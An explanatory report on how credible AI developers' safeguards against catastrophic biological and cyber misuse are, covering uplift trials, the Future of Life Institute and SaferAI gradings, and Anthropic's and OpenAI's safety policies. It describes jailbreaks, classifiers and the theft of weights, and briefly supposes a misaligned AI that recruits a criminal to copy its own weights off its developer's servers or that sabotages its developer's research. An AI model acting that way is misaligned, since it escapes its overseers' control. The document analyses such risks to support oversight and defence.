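# Are AI developers' safeguards against catastrophic misuse credible?

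## Catastrophic misuse and the two ways to argue that a model is safe

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause mass casualties or comparably severe damage. Since 2025, four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, have said that their strongest models might help someone do this, and that they have safeguards to prevent it. A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a model's dangerous capabilities. Critics dispute how far those safeguards can be trusted.

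*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the risks of AI by who intends harm. In misuse, a person uses the model to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In an accident, nobody intends harm. For example, a system that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. In misalignment, the system itself acts against its developer's intent, which is what people usually mean by losing control of AI. These categories can overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it off the developer's servers.

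Discussion of how people could misuse large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, centers on biological weapons and cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025), every safety framework that leading developers had released by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic focuses on biology partly because a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Its other reason is that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have reduced the material obstacles, so lack of know-how is a larger part of what still stops an attacker. The company classes a biological attack as a low-probability, high-impact risk. A model can carry out many steps of a cyberattack itself because the work happens on computers, whereas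 a biological attack still requires someone to do laboratory work.

### Where the safeguards sit

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Users of a hosted model reach it through the developer's servers, without getting access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

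Developers protect a hosted model with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate models called classifiers screen requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 passes a blocked request to a less capable model. Developers also monitor for abuse that got past these layers, so that they can ban accounts and repair the classifiers. They limit the riskiest capabilities to vetted users. They also secure the weights against theft, and all the other layers depend on this because someone who steals the weights can disable the other safeguards.

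### Inability and safeguards

A developer can argue in two ways that a model is safe from catastrophic misuse. The inability argument is that the model cannot help enough to matter. The safeguard argument is that it could, but something prevents people from getting that help. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) laid out the steps of each argument before developers had much need of the safeguard argument.

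To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a developer starts with a red team (people who play the attacker), which lists the ways someone could cause one with the model if nothing restrained it. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless but chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real plan. The developer trains the model on these tasks to make sure that a failure reflects missing ability and not a failure to draw that ability out. If the model still fails, the argument holds, provided that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers would be. Clymer and colleagues think this condition is hard to justify, because outsiders will keep building software around a model that makes it more useful.

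The safeguard argument repeats these steps with the restrictions switched on, so the red team has to fail against the system that users get. Clymer and colleagues call this "control". They treat trained refusals separately, as part of the model's own trustworthiness, though in practice developers rely on both. They predicted that developers would rely first on arguments from inability and move to control as models improved.

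A sound inability argument holds on any computer, so it covers stolen weights and would even justify publishing them. A safeguard argument holds only where the safeguards run, so the developer must also show that the weights will stay there. This kind of argument is also harder to complete. Shah and colleagues say that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they concede that relating this difficulty to the overall risk needs more research.

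### The shift of 2025

Until the spring of 2025, developers relied on the argument that their models were not capable enough to help someone cause a catastrophe. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its previous model had not required them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic called the step precautionary. It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help people with a basic scientific education enough to cross its capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, but it had not determined that the model had crossed it.

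The others followed within three months. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) lists OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, and xAI with Grok 4 in August. xAI had released Grok 4 in July without saying that it needed such safeguards. By August, all four companies said that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons.

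Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had reviewed the published test results for these models' immediate predecessors in June and argued that the inability claims were badly supported (Stein-Perlman 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*). OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3, which approached the maximum score on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without explaining why such scores meant o3 had not yet reached that point. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro and shared results from six multiple-choice tests, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 using thresholds whose meaning it mostly did not explain. An OpenAI model solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises, and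 the company did not say what score would have counted as dangerous.

His other complaint was that companies did too little to find out what their models could do. Meta had judged a model safe based on cyber tests. When outside researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's reasoning had been wrong.

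A reader who commented on the post thought the companies' high bars were defensible because tests of this kind leave out the long, continuous work that real projects demand, so a high score proves little about danger. This is a fair point, but if the tests cannot show that a model is dangerous, they also cannot support the companies' claim that it is harmless. Low scores had been decent evidence of inability, but by 2025 there were few left to cite. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had gone from mostly below expert scores in early 2023 to clearly above them on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

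### What human uplift trials found

A more direct method is to give a model to some people and not to others, and compare how they do. The aim is to estimate uplift, which is how much having the model increases a person's chance of causing harm. Measuring uplift directly would be unethical, so each trial instead assesses a written plan, a set of answers, or harmless laboratory work.

In Anthropic's trial for Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The institute listed no such trial from the other six developers it covered. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) cites Anthropic's own report of a 2.53-fold gain in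 plan quality over the internet-only group, though the figure is rough because the groups were so small. Anthropic also found "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", as quoted by The Stack.

A larger computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. It reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. On a test of practical virology, the assisted novices scored 28%, against 5% for the unassisted and 22% for experts, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question. Models made no difference on one set of tasks, for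 which the organizers had given everyone the key scientific paper at the start. A good part of the benefit elsewhere may therefore come from finding the right source.

Zhang and colleagues add that 89.6% of the assisted novices showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the finding applies mostly to models from before the shift, which their developers had said did not need strong safeguards.

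Laboratory studies have produced much weaker results. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, partly because everyone did well. The main evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 novices spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to work out on their own how to do a series of tasks that together model making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the leading models of the day, with no classifiers running, and half had only the internet.

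Four of the 77 people who could use models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 who could not (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. People in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

This result doesn't prove that there was no uplift, because so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the effect was probably positive and modest, and a fivefold effect looks very unlikely for those models and those users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, interprets the laboratory and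 computer-based trials together as showing that models help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

It is unclear how far this result carries over to later models. One of the trial's co-authors, in a personal post on the website of the evaluation group METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial ran. The post adds that trials may understate what a model can do, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. For instance, about 40% of participants given a model never uploaded an image. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* objects to the choice of participants, arguing that uplift to experts matters more and will come first.

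Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 went some way towards measuring how much the model helps trained users. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with safeguards for general release. Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled user of language models, developed catastrophic scenarios. They reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise, six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, designed a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. The pairs had 16 hours, and outside graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three pairs that had one. Anthropic counts this among its strongest evidence that the model can substitute for rare expertise. The evidence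 is weak, because chance alone would put two pairs without a specialist on top one time in five, and no pair worked without the model. The time saving is more informative, though it depends on the graders' estimates.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) examines the narrower question of what its new model, Beam, would add to the help already available. In a small trial, Reflection compared Beam with a rival's model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

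### How much the safeguards have to carry

If a model multiplies a novice's success by 1.4 on single laboratory tasks but helps little with the whole project, safeguards can fail fairly often without adding much danger. But in August 2026 Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If so, nearly all the protection comes from the safeguards, and a single reliable way around them would greatly increase the danger. The inability argument still applies to weaker models such as the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, whose uplift Anthropic judged to be limited.

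No published trial settles where the strongest current models fall between these points. The forecasters surveyed in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged the stakes to be large, associating a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A good laboratory trial takes months, but developers usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. In the post on METR's website, the 153-person trial's co-author therefore urges developers to build safeguards before a trial shows the need. A company can tighten safeguards after a worrying trial result only if it hosts the model and has not published the weights.

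## What "credible" means and the claim that no developer's plan qualifies

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) states the critics' claim most plainly. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades the leading AI companies twice a year. It graded eight in December 2025 and wrote that "none has demonstrated a credible plan for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control".

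That sentence joins two different risks, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other. A classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses does little to stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research. The "or" also allows two readings. The institute could mean that no company has a credible plan for either risk, in which case one credible plan against misuse would refute the claim. It could also mean that no company has a plan that covers both, which would stay true as long as loss of control remains unsolved, however good the safeguards against misuse become.

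The evidence behind the claim is mostly about loss of control. It comes from the index's "Existential Safety" part, which deals with future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers looked at each company's strategy, its monitoring of its own models for misalignment, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. None of these measures how well a safeguard stops a malicious user. The institute recommended that all eight companies present a credible plan for "controlling and aligning" very advanced AI, or make clear that they do not intend to build it.

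The wording of the claim has since changed. Euronews (2025) reported "a lack of credible strategies", which is a stronger statement, because a company may have a good plan that it has kept private and so not demonstrated. The institute itself changed the claim in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that none of the leading companies has a credible plan for controlling its own increasingly autonomous AI, which leaves out both misuse and the word "demonstrated". Neither edition gives a separate verdict on plans against misuse, so that part of the claim needs its own argument.

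### Three senses of "credible"

People who call a safeguard credible may mean that it stops the attackers in question, that someone has shown that it does, or that the developer will keep it in force. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates questions about safety frameworks in a similar way. "Effectiveness" covers whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, "assurance" covers whether third parties can confirm this, and "adherence" covers whether the company will follow it. The rubric uses "credibility" more narrowly than the critics do, for only part of effectiveness, so a framework can score well on credibility even if the company is likely to abandon it.

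The differences matter most when a safeguard is credible in one sense but not another. If a developer has an excellent safeguard but publishes none of its tests, the safeguard still protects people, but outsiders cannot tell this developer from one that has a poor safeguard and also publishes nothing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency and poor practice look alike in its own grading. Google DeepMind came close to this example in 2025, when it used classifiers on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, gave almost no information about them. Developers have a good reason to withhold details, because a full account of how testers broke a safeguard would help the next attacker. Alaga and colleagues suggest an audit by independent experts who can see confidential material. A safeguard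 can therefore be credible without public test results, but only if someone with no stake in the answer has seen them.

Suppose that outsiders have tested a safeguard thoroughly and published the results, but the company may switch it off whenever it likes. The safeguard is credible today, but much less credible as a guide to how dangerous the next few years will be. A developer should have some freedom to change its safeguards, since it ought to loosen a classifier that keeps blocking legitimate biologists if it can do so safely. But it matters which reasons for a change the company will accept. If it replaces the classifier with something that tests show to be as good, the model's users are no more dangerous than before, whereas if it drops the classifier because a competitor has none, the protection disappears when commercial pressure is highest.

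The hardest case is a sound, well-tested and binding safeguard on a hosted model when anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. The safeguard is credible in all three senses but prevents almost no harm, because an attacker will use the other model. The developer's marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to that from models already available, is close to zero. Its absolute risk, meaning all the harm people could do with its model, may still be large. But the marginal risk would be just as low without the safeguard, so if every company considers only marginal risk, none has a reason to be the first to adopt one.

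This case shows the difference between a credible safeguard and a credible plan for preventing catastrophe. A company can build the safeguard alone, but whether a catastrophe happens also depends on what other companies release. The institute's sentence, taken literally, therefore sets a standard that no developer could meet. It is fairer to ask whether a developer can keep its own model from being used to cause a catastrophe.

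### The claim as an argument with five conditions

The critics mostly state their conclusion and attach grades to it. The full argument would be: a developer's plan against misuse is credible only if its safeguards meet five conditions; every developer's safeguards fail at least one; therefore no developer has a credible plan. The conditions below come from the critics and from published schemes for grading safety frameworks, but none of these authors groups them into five.

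1. The developer argues from evidence to a stated level of risk. Alaga and colleagues want to see a causal path from each part of a framework to an acceptable level of risk, with experiments or case studies to support it. They accept agreement among experts as weaker evidence. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, add that a developer should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm.
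2. The safeguard holds against the relevant attackers over time. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues rewards safety margins, overlapping safeguards and stress tests. Stelling and colleagues also want developers to keep testing after release, because attackers find new methods even when the model stays the same.
3. The safeguards cover every route to the capability. This comes from *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, in which Stein-Perlman points out that extremists can reach a model through the developer's servers or by getting hold of its weights, so a company has to block both.
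4. The safeguard stays in force when it is costly. For Alaga and colleagues this depends on money, incentives and staff whom the product team cannot overrule. The panel for Future of Life Institute objected in 2026 that companies had made their commitments depend on what competitors do.
5. Outsiders can check it. Alaga and colleagues ask for clear commitments, reviews by independent experts and regular audits of whether the company does what it wrote down.

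The argument is valid, but its conclusion is easy to reach because failing one condition is enough to disqualify a developer. A company that nearly meets all five conditions gets the same verdict as one that ignores them. A defender can also reply that staying in force and being open to checks are conditions for trusting a safeguard, and that a safeguard can work today without either. That is correct, but it doesn't help people outside the company, who have to decide whether to rely on the safeguard without seeing it at work.

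Most of the disagreement is about how strictly to read the conditions. The demand for a stated level of risk is the clearest example. Clymer and colleagues observed in 2024 that people were calling on developers to prove their systems safe without saying what the proof should look like. One of their examples was a proposed California law under which developers would make a "positive safety determination". There is also no agreed standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own. On a very strict reading, the ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe, a possibility Alaga and colleagues allow. No developer accepts anything like that. A lenient reading might only require a company to show how much skill and time an attacker would need to get past its safeguards, and to explain why few people who want to cause mass harm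 have both. Some published evidence at least addresses that question.

The demand for openness can also conflict with the demand for robustness. The more a company reveals about how its classifiers fail, the easier they are for outsiders to judge and for attackers to beat.

### What the gradings measured

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, seven reviewers, all AI researchers or governance specialists, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff compiled evidence available up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, journalism and benchmark results. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Each reviewer gave letter grades for the domains in their field, using an absolute standard, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged these grades within each domain and then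 averaged the six domain scores.

Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. The table shows the institute's grades overall and in the three domains closest to catastrophic risk. The last column lists the scores Stelling and colleagues gave the companies' safety frameworks in 2025.

| Company | Overall, 2026 | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Framework score, 2025 |
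|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F | no framework |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | no framework |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | no framework |

The institute's text does not always match its table. The text lists OpenAI's overall grade as C+, and it lists the highest grade for Existential Safety as C-, but the highest in the table is D+.

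The overall grade is a poor guide to misuse. A third of it comes from matters such as company structure, whistleblower protection, published system prompts and positions on legislation. Another sixth comes from a domain that includes watermarks, privacy and military contracts. The Safety Frameworks domain is more relevant, because it covers the safeguards a company promises and what triggers them. On the reviewers' grading scale for that domain, an F means "no credible framework", a C means a basic framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance, and a B means a robust one with minor gaps. Only DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, and Anthropic got a B-, which is closer to robust than to basic. So in the domain closest to misuse, the institute's own panel did not find that every company lacks a credible framework.

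The institute's summary is also harsher on safeguards than the detailed findings justify. It lists Anthropic's classifiers among several constructive attempts that panelists judged "entirely inadequate". In the detailed findings, one reviewer uses those words about Anthropic's mitigation plan, in a passage about losing control of self-improving AI. The reviewer was not assessing whether the classifiers stop would-be terrorists.

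The reviewers did have complaints that bear on misuse. Companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, so the public cannot tell what evidence would lead to stronger safeguards. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute selected, although Anthropic had run one on Opus 4 the year before. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside evaluators. Four companies had also weakened earlier pledges to pause development.

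The index contains much less about whether safeguards hold against attackers. The winter edition dropped two tests of robustness, one by the UK government's AI Security Institute and one by the technology company Cisco, because nobody could repeat them on newer models. It replaced them with a set of benchmarks that includes resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block) and misuse for bioweapons. These benchmarks provide some evidence, but they count towards a domain called "Current Harms", where reviewers weighed them together with fairness and user privacy.

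Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI asked the narrower question of what the companies' safety frameworks commit them to. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%.

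The shortfall differs between governance and risk analysis. A company that copied the best existing practices would score 75% on governance, while the median score is 20%, so companies could fix much of this shortfall by copying each other. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. On risk analysis, combining the best existing practices would yield only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and several used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. This suggests that companies have mostly not chosen to accept outside checks and firm rules, and that nobody has yet worked out how to state the level of risk well.

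A framework earns 50% on a criterion if it addresses the matter moderately well with important gaps, so a score of 34% is not equivalent to failing an exam. Stelling and colleagues also call their benchmark aspirational. They gave credit for making a commitment, regardless of its quality, so a company could earn points for setting a capability threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. Firm wording matters a great deal, since "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". That is partly why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. The institute's reviewers ranked the two companies in the opposite order.

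Some of the scores are out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%. The paper discloses this conflict of interest. The two gradings are also not independent. For its Safety Frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though the institute's own reviewers assigned the grades. Their agreement that the frameworks are weak therefore counts for less than agreement between two separate investigations would.

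### Objections to the gradings

One objection concerns who did the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panelists share its concerns, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. People who worry about a risk are often the ones who have studied it, so this alone does not discredit the grades. A stronger reason for suspicion is that one of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

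The effect on misuse is probably small, since that indicator is one of ten in the Information Sharing domain. It is harder to tell whether the panel was too severe elsewhere, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential even though it asks companies for more openness. Outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one strict grader pulled an average down.

A more serious objection is that the grades rest largely on what companies have written and disclosed rather than on outcomes. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify company claims and must assume official reports are truthful. The other safeguards depend on protecting model weights, but the institute did not try to grade spending on that protection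 because companies rarely disclose it.

A company's grade can be too low if its private practices are stronger than its written policy, or too high if it breaks its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on the model's safety tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing the results. Low grades are therefore good evidence that companies have not shown their safeguards to be adequate, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards fail.

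Mistral, the French developer that ranked last, told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight models. It argued that businesses can add the controls they need to such a model, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Businesses that want controls can add them, but that doesn't prevent misuse, because an attacker who downloads the model won't add any.

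Outsiders can examine an open-weight model far more thoroughly than a hosted one, so Mistral does well on one aspect of being open to checks. But the institute already gives some credit for this, because it counts releasing weights as support for outside research. Two reviewers in the winter edition worried that releasing the weights of frontier models might do more harm than good. Mistral's F for its safety framework is more simply explained by its failure to publish one, despite having signed an international commitment to do so. Meta's framework, which covers both open and closed releases, earned a C-.

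### A milder verdict on hosted models

Stein-Perlman severely criticised the companies' claims in 2025, but in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* he took a more favourable view of safeguards against misuse through hosted models than the institute's sentence implies. He thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined a reasonable plan built on classifiers and had "decent evidence" that their safeguards were fairly robust. He did not think this amounted to a full safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk stays below a stated level. He was also unsure whether some companies kept their safeguards running all the time.

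Stein-Perlman was less impressed by the other companies. Google DeepMind had published too little to judge. xAI had said that it used "filters" against biological and chemical weapons without explaining what they were, and its model still answered direct requests about making sarin, a nerve gas. He allowed that xAI might have chosen not to block these requests, and that its filters might be narrow but effective. The claim that no developer's plan qualifies therefore hides differences between companies, since two of them had partly shown as early as 2025 that their safeguards worked.

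He called misuse through hosted models "a relatively small problem" for several reasons. He considered misuse a smaller danger overall than some others, and thought misalignment and the theft of weights were much further from being solved. He argued that a developer only has to prevent help that goes beyond what people can get from open-weight, stolen or poorly guarded models, and that the methods for doing so are largely known. He also expected everyone to notice that misuse is serious before it becomes catastrophic, and said that in the worst case companies can stop offering their models widely.

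Some of these reasons are now stronger than others. Developers still know how to build safeguards against misuse, which is an advantage over problems such as misalignment, where the basic method is in doubt. The comparison with other available models is less reassuring if a model can give attackers capabilities they could not find elsewhere, as Anthropic wrote of Fable 5 in August 2026. The expectation of a warning is plausible for cyberattacks, which tend to be numerous and vary in size, but weaker for biological attacks, because the first successful one could be the catastrophe.

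The last resort, withdrawing the model, works only if the company is willing to give up the revenue. But three of the four policies Stein-Perlman examined (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's) allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones.

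## What the leading developers have committed to

The safety frameworks that critics grade began as voluntary promises. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for testing their models for severe risks and reducing those risks, and four more joined later. The evaluation group METR had proposed such protocols in 2023, and Anthropic had published the first one that September.

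By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. All twelve policies described safeguards for deployed models, but only nine included capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. These counts show which subjects the policies addressed, but not how firmly the companies committed themselves, which depends on the wording.

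### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and use them.

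A model crosses the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. Anthropic adds the test that, with the model's help, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from top programs, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon must be capable of doing at least as much damage as COVID-19.

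Anthropic last changed this threshold in May 2026, in its words "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The corresponding threshold in 2025 concerned helping "moderately resourced state programs", but the attacker Anthropic now describes need not have government backing.

Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or cyber operations. Its 2025 policy covered nuclear and radiological weapons along with chemical and biological ones, and METR listed cyber operations among that policy's subjects. The current threshold closest to hacking is for models that automate the work of top research teams, where Anthropic recommends protection against every user, including those supported by a leading state. Anthropic also notes that its usage policy deals with risks outside the scaling policy. Still, a Claude model could become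 much better at hacking without triggering any new safeguard against hackers under the scaling policy.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. It expects to carry out its own plans whatever other companies do, but it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It made this change in February 2026 and justified it by pointing to competitors.

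At the lower threshold, Anthropic's plans are close to the recommendation. Anthropic plans to keep or improve the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. These include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls for the model weights. Under the recommendation, a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

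The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is wider at the higher threshold. It recommends safeguards that make even well-funded attackers unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It thinks this probably requires security around SL4 on a scale by the research institute RAND, which runs from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against the most capable states). Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections "at least as strong" as the existing ones to more kinds of requests, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. The plan doesn't include SL4. Anthropic also doesn't say that it expects to meet the recommended standard, as it does for the lower threshold. So for the more dangerous models, it has committed to at least its existing level of protection, but not to the level it thinks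 the danger calls for.

The phrase "strong argument" replaces the lists of controls that earlier versions of the policy set out in advance for each AI Safety Level. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and writes that third parties would ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, Anthropic makes its case in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

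A flexible standard, such as a requirement for a strong argument, lets a developer use the best evidence available at the time, but it makes violations hard to identify. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the original policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right. But it could identify them only because the policy set a deadline and specified a method.

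*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. On balance, GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk other companies' models already pose. The board must also approve changes to the policy. As an internal check, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff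 can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI applied it to its newest models in September 2026. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Critical ones create a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector", one "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

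In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. A model is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous. It is also rated Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

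In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or it might automate the search for useful vulnerabilities and their exploitation. For Critical, OpenAI gives two conditions, and either is enough:

- With suitable tools, the model can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, with no human involved. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.
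- When a person gives it nothing more than a general goal, the model can work out and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-defended targets.

A model could meet the first condition with familiar techniques if it applied them to enough systems. The second requires a new strategy, but the strategy does not have to work against many kinds of target. OpenAI does not give a number for "many" or explain how new a strategy has to be.

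A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework sets no standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified one, and says it expects to update the framework before any model reaches the Critical level.

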